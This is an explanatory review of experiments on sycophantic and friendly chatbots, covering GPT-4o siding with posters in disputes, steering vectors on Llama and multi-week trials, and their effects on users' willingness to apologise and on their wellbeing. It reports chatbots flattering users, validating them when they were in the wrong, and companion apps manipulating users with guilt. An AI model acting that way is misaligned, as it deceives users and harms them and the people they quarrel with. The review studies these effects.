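In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one dispute, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his parents, and then his siblings, that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of the day. Some participants read a reply saying that the man had handled things as cautiously as he could, while others read that he was in the wrong. Both groups then wrote a message to the other person in the story and answered questions, mostly on seven-point scales.

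The table gives the published estimates of how much higher or lower people scored after an agreeable reply than after a critical one. The last column comes from a separate experiment with live conversations.

| Outcome | First scenario experiment | Second scenario experiment | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
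| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

The second scenario experiment is new in the *Science* version. In it, the team told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Readers trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply swayed them just as much. A label saying that advice comes from an AI therefore probably won't protect people from flattery. The reply swayed people more if they thought the adviser was objective.

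The team also varied the tone of the replies in the first experiment. The first column of the table covers replies in a neutral, machine-like voice. When both replies sounded like a close friend, the agreeable one still changed people's judgment of the quarrel by about two points, but by the preprint's estimates its lead on quality and intention to return fell to about a quarter of a point. The friendly voice slightly helped the critical reply and slightly hurt the agreeable one. Only the change in trust in its integrity was statistically clear in the published analysis, so this is only a hint that people mind criticism less when it is delivered kindly.

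The critical replies also had faults. The neutral-toned one in the pregnancy story suggests that the man's insensitivity may explain why his sister-in-law isn't close to his family, but the family she isn't close to in the story is her own. A reader who marked that reply down may have been objecting to the unfair accusation.

### Advice about a real one

The live experiment is closer to ordinary use. Its 800 participants had each experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, or leaving a sibling out of a small party. Each discussed the episode with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The team instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It told both to be polite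 and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the participant asked about it.

The effects were smaller than in the imagined quarrels. On the seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated their feeling of being in the right at about 5.2, compared with 4.2 for the critical version. They rated their willingness to make amends at about 4.4, compared with 4.9. Even people whose chatbot had taken their side throughout leaned slightly towards making amends.

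The agreeable version was realistic. When the team gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed the users at similar rates. The critical version has no commercial counterpart, since nobody sells a chatbot that judges every user's conduct morally unacceptable. The team also chose conflicts in which a reasonable person could side with either party, so no one had established that the participants were in the wrong. Presumably the critical version judged some participants unfairly, and the agreeable version judged some fairly.

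Part of the gap in willingness to repair may come from people whom the critical chatbot made to feel guilty without good reason. Also, someone who prefers a chatbot that backs them to one that condemns them regardless doesn't necessarily like flattery. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, raters disliked undeserved pushback at least as much as they liked undeserved agreement.

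The critical chatbot lost surprisingly little approval, given that it was instructed to condemn its users. After eight rounds of disapproval, its quality rating was less than half a point below the agreeable version's. Intention to return was 13% higher for the agreeable version, a difference a company would certainly notice, but the critical one kept most of its appeal. A chatbot that criticised users only when criticism was warranted might lose very little.

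Such a chatbot might work by raising the other person's point of view without ruling on who was right. In the conversations, the critical version often asked participants to consider how the other person saw things, while the agreeable one did so in fewer than 10% of its replies. The team did not test whether raising the other person's view would be enough to change people's willingness to repair the relationship.

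### What the chatbot is compared with

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, accepts that these experiments show what more agreement does compared with less. He doubts that they show what chatbots do to people, because that depends on what the chatbot replaces. Many people would otherwise discuss a quarrel with a spouse or a friend, who may be quicker to take their side than any chatbot. The human advisers behind the 39% were Reddit commenters and professional columnists, who are strangers and risk little by being blunt. Compared with a sympathetic spouse, or with brooding alone, the same chatbot might look harmless or even useful.

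This is a fair objection to the word "harmful" in the paper's summary. But friends differ from chatbots in more than how often they agree. A friend may know the sister-in-law, remember the last three quarrels and say something different next week. Counting endorsements doesn't measure these differences, so we don't know which way the comparison would come out.

A neutral chatbot seems to be the missing comparison group, but it is hard to build because people often took neutral replies as approval, Myra Cheng's team reports. Another option is to include an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It Is People Who Choose Agreeable AI"), describes an experiment of this kind by Hall and Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In it, 438 people picked a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed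 it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behavior.

People found the validating chatbot more appealing than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their own thoughts further. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on enjoyment, appeal and depth of thought.

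People preferred the chatbot that was in some sense less helpful, at least for anyone who wanted to think the problem through. The evidence on learning is weak, because people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they also write at length when they are defending themselves. The result for the default chatbot is more useful. Instructions to be agreeable added little to what an ordinary chatbot already did, so ordinary users are probably missing whatever benefit came from being challenged. According to Lee, Hall and Hart lean towards the view that chatbots are agreeable because people want validation. Their experiment is evidence that people want it, but it can't show how that affected any chatbot's training.

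Agreement may also affect opinions and self-image. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers a preprint by Rathje and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. If the same is true of conversations about quarrels, the gaps in the table combine the effect of the agreeable chatbot with an opposite effect from the critical one, and only the first would count as harm done by flattery.

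This looks like the opposite of what Conlon and Schwardmann found with an ordinary chatbot, but the two results may be compatible, because a chatbot built to agree may give more support than people expect and discount. Certainty also isn't a measure of wellbeing. It hurts people who are mistaken and about to act on the mistake, but it may save others some worry.

### Who loses when nobody apologises

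These results bear on wellbeing only if we assume that people are better off when they are more willing to make amends. The willingness score combines three statements: that the person should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change certain aspects of themselves so that it doesn't happen again.

In the example of the ex's art show, suppose the woman kept quiet about her visit because she knew her partner would be hurt. An apology might do them both good, and a chatbot that talked her out of it would have deprived her of that chance. Now suppose her partner objects to every friend she has. Resolving to change herself would then be bad for her, but it would still count as an improvement on the scale. The agreeable chatbot would have served her better in this case, and the critical one might have done her serious harm.

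In the pregnancy story, the sister-in-law loses the most, because she doesn't get an apology. The man may lose too, if she avoids him for the next few Christmases, or he may never notice. Some quarrels fade on their own. A sister who wasn't invited to a small party may stop caring within a week, and then the missing apology harms neither her nor her brother.

The harm to the sister-in-law is a good reason to build chatbots differently, but it isn't evidence that approval conflicts with the user's wellbeing. A chatbot could benefit everyone who uses it and still harm the people they quarrel with. The word "prosocial" in the paper's title refers to behavior that benefits others, and the team did not ask how participants' own lives were going. The experiments are therefore less direct evidence than they first appear on whether chatbots that please their users make those users worse off.

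Users may still lose something. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that advice from real people can cause "social friction", which feels bad but teaches us how to get along with others. Someone who takes every quarrel to an agreeable chatbot would get less of this friction and might slowly become worse at getting along with others. This is plausible, particularly for a teenager who is still learning how friendships work. But researchers can't test it with one conversation, and the user still faces some friction, because the person they quarrelled with is usually still angry.

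The size of any loss of wellbeing depends on what happened after the experiment ended, which nobody recorded. This is true whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of informed desires, or goods such as friendship.

### From intentions to conduct

Nobody checked whether participants actually apologised. In the live experiment, the conflicts were in the past, and some had probably been settled long before. Saying you should apologise for something that happened years ago commits you to little. Participants also answered minutes after the chatbot gave its opinion, before they had slept on it or talked to anyone else.

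The best evidence about behavior comes from the messages that people wrote in the imagined quarrels. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Writing an apology is closer to actually apologising than ticking a box is. But the recipients were fictional, so apologising had no consequences, and the preprint shows that participants were asked to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong". People who have just read a verdict will tend to repeat it when they have to argue for one. The researchers also describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning that they had not committed to it in advance.

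The effect could be smaller or larger in real quarrels. A man who decides not to apologise may change his mind when his brother calls. He may also repeat the chatbot's reasons in an argument with his wife, or go back to it whenever he has doubts. Some Claude users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, so people do sometimes act on a chatbot's advice, but these cases don't show how often a half-point change in willingness would affect what someone does.

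To find out, researchers would need to recruit people in the middle of a quarrel and contact them again a few weeks later. Ideally they would also ask the other person, who knows whether an apology arrived and whether it helped. However, at the end of the live experiment, the team told participants that it had assigned the chatbot's stance and that the verdict was not a real judgment of them. Ethically, the team had to tell them, but doing so weakens whatever influence a follow-up would try to measure. A later study could reduce this problem by comparing two versions of a chatbot that people already use, one somewhat less agreeable than the other and neither instructed to condemn anyone.

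### If people could see the effect

The case for a real conflict would be much stronger if people still chose the agreeable chatbot after learning what it had done to their judgment, but none of these experiments asked participants whether they would. Many participants seem not to have realised that the chatbot was siding with them. In their written comments, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeable version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical version. They may have liked it partly because they thought it was fair. The preprint suggests that preferences might shift once the sycophancy is visible, much as people stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

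That happened to some of the heavy users in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits*. Everyone interviewed who had relied on a chatbot during a difficult period eventually came to find its validation hollow or exaggerated. One woman's view changed when she pasted in a conversation and the chatbot started validating her boss by mistake. Another user turned down the chatbot's personality settings. But the headline quotes someone who had noticed the flattery and still enjoyed it, and we can't tell from a handful of interviews which reaction is more common.

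People may also still like some validation after thinking it over, because it can be useful. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant got no new ideas but valued the confirmation that "there isn't something I'm missing". Another received plenty of validation but wrote, "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

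People can't directly see how a chatbot's reply affected them. A man who read that he had been considerate at Christmas will never know what he would otherwise have written to his sister-in-law. Researchers could instead tell him that half of the people who read the agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who read the other one, and then ask which chatbot he wants for his next quarrel. Some people would reasonably answer that they had nothing to apologise for. Myra Cheng's team came close to running this test. It told everyone in the live experiment which kind of chatbot they had talked to, but only after asking whether they would use the chatbot again. Repeating the question afterwards would have taken a minute and helped to separate the people who wanted agreement from those who thought they were getting an honest opinion.

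## Whether the appeal and the harm last over weeks

After several weeks with a chatbot that pleases them, people may tire of it or come to rely on it more, and a single conversation can't show which. In 2025 and 2026, three research teams randomly assigned people to chatbots that behaved differently and had them come back repeatedly over five days to four weeks. People found a friendly chatbot much more engaging than a reserved one at first, but only a little more engaging a month later. By contrast, people with an agreeable chatbot felt better understood as the weeks passed. There is less evidence of harm, mainly a small difference in how satisfied people were with their contact with others.

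### Making one chatbot more or less friendly

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change its behavior. A prompt telling the chatbot to be friendly would have been unreliable because users could have asked it to stop.

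The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. As it processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. At layer 31, the team replaced the activations *h* with

$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+\lambda v$$

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. With λ at 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and told the user more about itself over time. With λ at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was the ordinary Llama. The other two versions used 0.5 and −0.5.

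To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one reserved reply to the same message. They adjusted *v* to make the average of this penalty as small as possible:

$$-\log\sigma\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{dv}(\text{friendly})}{P(\text{friendly})}-\log\frac{P_{dv}(\text{reserved})}{P(\text{reserved})}\right]\right)$$

Each fraction divides a reply's probability with steering by its probability without it. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β was 0.1. At each use, *d* was randomly 1 or −1, so that the same vector would make friendly replies more likely when added and reserved replies more likely when subtracted. A vector with no effect has a penalty of 0.69. If adding the vector made the friendly reply four times as likely and the reserved one a quarter as likely, the penalty would fall to 0.56.

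The researchers then simulated users who asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to change its style, for example to "act more like a tool". Chatbots that relied on prompts shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, while the steered Llama shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, higher values of λ made the chatbot seem friendlier without making it noticeably less coherent.

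Steering Llama to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the team raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the main trial. The friendly versions therefore probably also agreed with users more, and the trial can't show whether people were responding to the friendliness or the agreement.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

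The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people warming to the reserved chatbot.

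The friendly versions' advantage in ratings was nearly three times as large after one conversation as it was a month later. This supports the view that companies collect ratings too early. But the friendly versions still led after 20 sessions, and we don't know whether the lead would have disappeared in another month. The lead may also have shrunk because participants got used to the jokes, rather than because they discovered that the chatbot had served them badly. They rated that day's conversation, and nobody asked them to rate earlier advice in hindsight.

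Participants did not rate the friendly versions as more helpful. The average difference over the month was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3), and it did not change significantly over time. These ratings are users' opinions of the help they got, so they don't measure helpfulness directly, but they suggest that people can enjoy a chatbot more without thinking it helps them more.

People approved most of the version with λ at 0.5, and less of the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may put people off. They also had GPT-4.1 score the friendliness of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28. If people respond to those models as they did to Llama, companies could gain some approval by making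 chatbots friendlier, but would start losing it if they went much further.

### Attachment without better health

Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions. Across all versions it rose by 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones.

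Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the statement no longer meant what it had on earlier Fridays. Someone who never minded a weekend without the chatbot might still have been sorry to lose it permanently. The trial therefore gives good evidence that friendliness makes parting sadder, but weaker evidence that attachment grew steadily.

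Over the same month, people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether they felt connected to the chatbot, felt understood by it and thought it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, then combined the answers into one score. Scores fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. They fell faster with the friendlier versions, though those still scored much higher on average. In a good friendship, the early excitement also fades, but people usually come to feel better understood.

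At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Although they would not be paid for the extra time, 44% did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Friendly versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than reserved ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of attachment and others out of politeness.

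People who had used a friendly version also expected to seek more companionship from AI in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, but the researchers asked immediately after the conversation and acknowledged that the shift might not last. Repeated conversations may be needed to make it last, although the two teams asked different questions.

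None of this came with a measurable change in emotional or social health. Kirk's team gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Participants' scores differed between the friendly and reserved versions by 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 for social health, in favor of the friendly versions (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

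These intervals are narrow, so the friendly versions probably neither helped nor harmed the average user much compared with the reserved ones. The friendly versions improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the reserved ones did, but this advantage also shrank over the month. The topic mattered slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy.

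### Liking and wanting

Kirk's team interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually occur together, but not always. Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* how they came to this view when most scientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure.

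In the experiments that changed Robinson and Berridge's minds, rats lost nearly all the dopamine in brain areas involved in reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing any other reward. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they didn't seem to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but is not needed for liking. In their theory, repeated drug use makes this system more sensitive in vulnerable people, so reminders of the drug trigger stronger and stronger wanting even if the drug gives less pleasure.

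This kind of wanting can be unconscious, so Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from an ordinary wish. They describe a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel, and the other gave salt water. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

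If people can want something without liking it, return visits are a poor measure of whether they benefit from a chatbot or even enjoy it. OpenAI has reasoned that people would not keep coming back to a product that was useless to them, but a company can't tell from a return visit whether the person expected to enjoy or benefit from it or only felt an urge to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues' warning about long sessions therefore applies to return visits too, even when the company runs an A/B test.

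Engagement can rise without enjoyment for other reasons. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines companion apps that try to keep users from leaving, for instance with the message "I exist solely for you". It suggests that people might stay out of guilt, curiosity or anger, and that this defensive engagement would probably be short-lived.

It is less clear that Kirk's participants developed wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense. Kirk's main measure of it was sadness when the conversations ended, but someone can be sad to finish a novel without any urge to read it again. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory partly because distress at stopping a drug did not explain addiction well, since people often relapse long after the distress has gone. The increase in future companionship that participants expected is closer to wanting, but it is a prediction of what they would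 do.

Kirk's team also estimated whether each participant's liking and sadness had gone up or down over the month, to see whether the two changed differently within the same person.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The team describes the 23% of participants whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signals of dependency. This standard is much looser than what clinicians or most users would mean by dependence, because a slight change in each direction is enough. Liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would have had both. The actual share was lower, which means liking and sadness tended to rise or fall together.

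The comparison between chatbots is more informative because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a reserved one, about one more showed this pattern. There was about one more for every 11 people who discussed personal problems with a friendly version instead of debating policy with a reserved one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found little sign of compulsion among people assigned to use a companion chatbot every day. After the study ended, 22% of them kept using it, while 62% of those assigned to play word games every day kept playing. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and the average could hide compulsive use in a vulnerable minority. Robinson and Berridge note that even with heroin, only 25% to 40% of people who try it become addicted.

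### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Friendliness and agreement changed together in Kirk's trial, so it provides little evidence about the effect of agreement alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied agreement more directly in five experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (May 2026). They varied GPT-4o's instructions but kept those on tone and style the same. The sycophantic version affirmed users' views and reasoning. For the neutral version, GPT-4o first wrote a reply without being told whether to take sides, and a second step removed any validating language. A challenging version, used in two of the experiments, pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning.

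In the first experiment, 228 people said what kinds of support they would want with a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64). They wanted information and practical advice from both about equally.

In the second experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt they had received more emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73) than those who talked to the neutral one, but no more information. People usually look to friends and family for emotional support and recognition.

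This could make friends and family seem less necessary. In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed the problem with a chatbot, and then imagined talking to that person. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need a little more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). People who feel that way may be less likely to contact the person they named, but nobody checked whether they were.

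The fourth experiment followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. The researchers assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about situations where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. The chatbots did not remember earlier conversations.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03).

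The satisfaction result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because Ibrahim and colleagues had listed the measure in advance only as exploratory. On the main measures taken before and after the three weeks, they found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in how well people felt understood by other people, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or how highly they rated themselves. Emotional wellbeing did not differ among the three chatbot groups either.

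It is also unclear which chatbot caused the difference. The researchers asked about social satisfaction in weekly surveys, which the group without a chatbot did not take. The sycophantic version may have made people less satisfied, or the neutral version may have made them more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see a friend's point of view. Comparing either version with no chatbot would need a design more like the one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

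Ibrahim's team propose that a very understanding chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the chatbot alone did not account for it. But the gap is calculated partly from how well people felt understood by their friends and family. Anyone who was unhappy with their friends that week would probably report both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction, whatever the chatbot had done. The explanation is plausible, but this analysis can't confirm it.

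In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the team found no evidence for another explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot turned users against the people they had quarrelled with. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral version did, and were no less able to take that person's perspective.

This doesn't contradict Myra Cheng's experiments, which compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one and asked people whether they had been in the right. People can feel more certain that they were right without blaming the other person more. Blame might still build up over several weeks of one-sided conversations.

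A sycophantic chatbot could also harm people by influencing what they do. Participants who used it said they were more likely to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice. If it encouraged someone to end a good friendship, the loss might not show in their satisfaction with the friends they still saw that week.

### What people chose when offered all three

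The three-week trial also measured how much people wanted the chatbot's advice. People who used the neutral version clearly preferred to ask friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) among people who used the sycophantic version, and the difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. The sycophantic group also consistently rated the conversations as more helpful and felt better after them.

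In the fifth experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version were more likely to value its objectivity.

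A majority preferred agreement, though not an overwhelming one. Participants chose after three exchanges with each chatbot, before they could know how any advice would turn out, so the experiment measures initial preference, much as a thumbs-up does. The people who had spent three weeks with one of the chatbots didn't get the same choice.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style probably won't be enough to protect them. This is a problem for Anderson and colleagues' proposal that users should pick a role such as concierge or coach, although the experiment tested a different kind of choice. Participants picked whichever unlabelled chatbot had felt best, whereas someone who selects a coach knows that it will challenge them, and may select it for that reason.

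### Personalisation and repetition

Commercial chatbots increasingly remember their users, which might increase attachment and agreement. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the effects of personalisation on 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of its earlier conversations with each person. Another group's chatbot received a profile based on each person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life, personality and values. The third group's chatbot had no personal information.

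Personalisation had little effect on how people felt about the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and neither personalised version differed significantly from the ordinary one. People in all three groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over the days, at similar rates. Kirk's team likewise found that memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people considered the chatbot.

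Personalisation did affect some behaviour. People whose chatbot remembered them came to disclose more pieces of personal information, although they did not describe the conversations as more intimate. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the ordinary group was. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalise must have caused the difference in that group, perhaps by making the chatbot presumptuous. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and the group with profiles largely caught up with the ordinary group.

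After five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advice had fallen in the ordinary and memory groups but not in the group whose chatbot had a profile. They suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. Their explanation is speculative, because the profile group's greater comfort with human advice, compared with the ordinary group, was significant for experts but only marginal for friends.

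It is harder to know why feelings changed over time than why they differed between groups. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but everyone had five sessions, and there was no group without a chatbot. People may have felt closer to the chatbot because they had talked to it more, or because the topic changed each day and some topics were more personal. The analysis also excluded the roughly one in ten people who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot least. Repeated conversation is a reasonable explanation for the increase in closeness, but the trial did not test it as rigorously as it tested personalisation.

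### Why the results differ

The three trials point in different directions on whether a pleasing chatbot keeps its appeal.

| | Friendliness trial | Sycophancy trial | Personalisation trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed between versions | Friendliness and, with it, agreement | Agreement | Personal information |
| Length | 4 weeks, 20 conversations | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | 5 days, 5 conversations |
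| Topics | Personal problems or UK policy | Personal dilemmas | Relationships |
| Change over time | People felt less understood | People felt better understood, except by the challenging version | People felt closer |
| Difference between versions | Shrank for engagingness and understanding | Grew for feeling understood | Stayed near zero for closeness |

Kirk's team measured both engagingness and feeling understood, and both declined for the friendly versions. The sycophancy trial found the opposite for feeling understood, so the difference between these measures doesn't explain the conflict.

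The underlying model may explain why feelings towards the chatbot fell in one trial and rose in another. Llama-3.1-70B is smaller than GPT-4o and may have become repetitive over 20 conversations, which would fit the fall in perceived understanding across all five of Kirk's versions. But this doesn't explain why the friendly versions lost their lead over reserved ones that ran on the same model. The difference in what the researchers varied seems more important there. A chatbot's jokes and claims about its own life may become tiresome once they are familiar, whereas agreement applies to a new problem each time. If so, friendliness would lose its appeal with use but sycophancy wouldn't. However, Kirk's friendly versions were probably more sycophantic too, and they still lost their lead.

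The choice of topics probably matters less. Half of Kirk's participants debated policy, which gives a chatbot fewer chances to be understanding. But the decline would probably have happened without those debates, because personal conversations in that trial also began with an advantage in engagingness and lost it over the month.

How long people use a chatbot could matter more. They may like it more over the first few sessions, as they did in the five-day trial, and tire of it after 15 or 20. Kirk's team summarised the change with a straight line, which would hide a short early rise. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a small trial of chatbots that coach people to exercise, found that ratings improved modestly with repeated use and that empathy made no consistent difference to them. But 18 participants did not finish the six weeks, and people who keep using a chatbot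 are likely to be those who like it.

The trials agree more about enjoyment. Kirk's friendly versions lifted mood less as the weeks passed. In the sycophancy trial, good feelings after conversations stayed flat or declined slightly, and feeling understood was the only response to the chatbot that grew. People may therefore come to value an agreeable chatbot for making them feel understood while enjoying it no more than they did at the start.

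The results on harm also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes. Kirk's trial would almost certainly have detected a drop in social health from friendly chatbots as large as the drop in social satisfaction from the sycophantic one, because its confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 0.02 standard deviations. But Kirk's questionnaires asked about loneliness and the support people had around them, which may change more slowly than satisfaction with the past week's conversations. A drop in satisfaction might be an early sign of loneliness, or it might never lead to anything worse.

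All three teams paid people about $12 to $20 an hour to keep coming back, often with a bonus for finishing. The pay kept participants who would otherwise have quit, so the researchers could see how weeks of use affected a fairly ordinary group of people. But it also meant that none of the trials measured how often people return voluntarily, which is what companies count. A woman who tired of her chatbot's praise by the second week still had a reason to finish the third, but she would probably have left a commercial app.

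## Whether using chatbots changes wellbeing at all

Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, or a friendly one with a reserved one, can't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. If chatbots make no difference to people's lives, making them more appealing may do little harm. And if heavy use is linked to loneliness only because lonely people use chatbots more, the link isn't evidence of harm. In the best direct test so far, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but their mood did not improve. Most of the other evidence is correlational or compares one kind of chatbot use with another.

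### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked US adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study.

The team randomly assigned people to type to ChatGPT, talk to it with an expressive voice, or talk to it with a formal voice. It also assigned some people to discuss whatever they liked and others to follow a daily prompt. The prompts were either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology.

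Participants filled in four questionnaires, and the researchers averaged each person's answers.

| Scale | Possible answers | What it asks | Average early in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | How often the person lacks companionship or feels left out | 2.22 |
| Socialising | 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people) | How many relatives and friends they have heard from lately, can confide in or could ask for help | 3.23 |
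| Emotional dependence | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Whether they need the chatbot and could not bear to lose it | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Whether they lose sleep over it, fail to cut down or hide their use | 1.20 |

The dependence scale uses very strong statements, such as "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". Most people disagree with nearly all of them, so the scale could miss someone who has merely stopped asking friends for advice. Participants first answered it after a week with the chatbot, so it can't show any change during that week.

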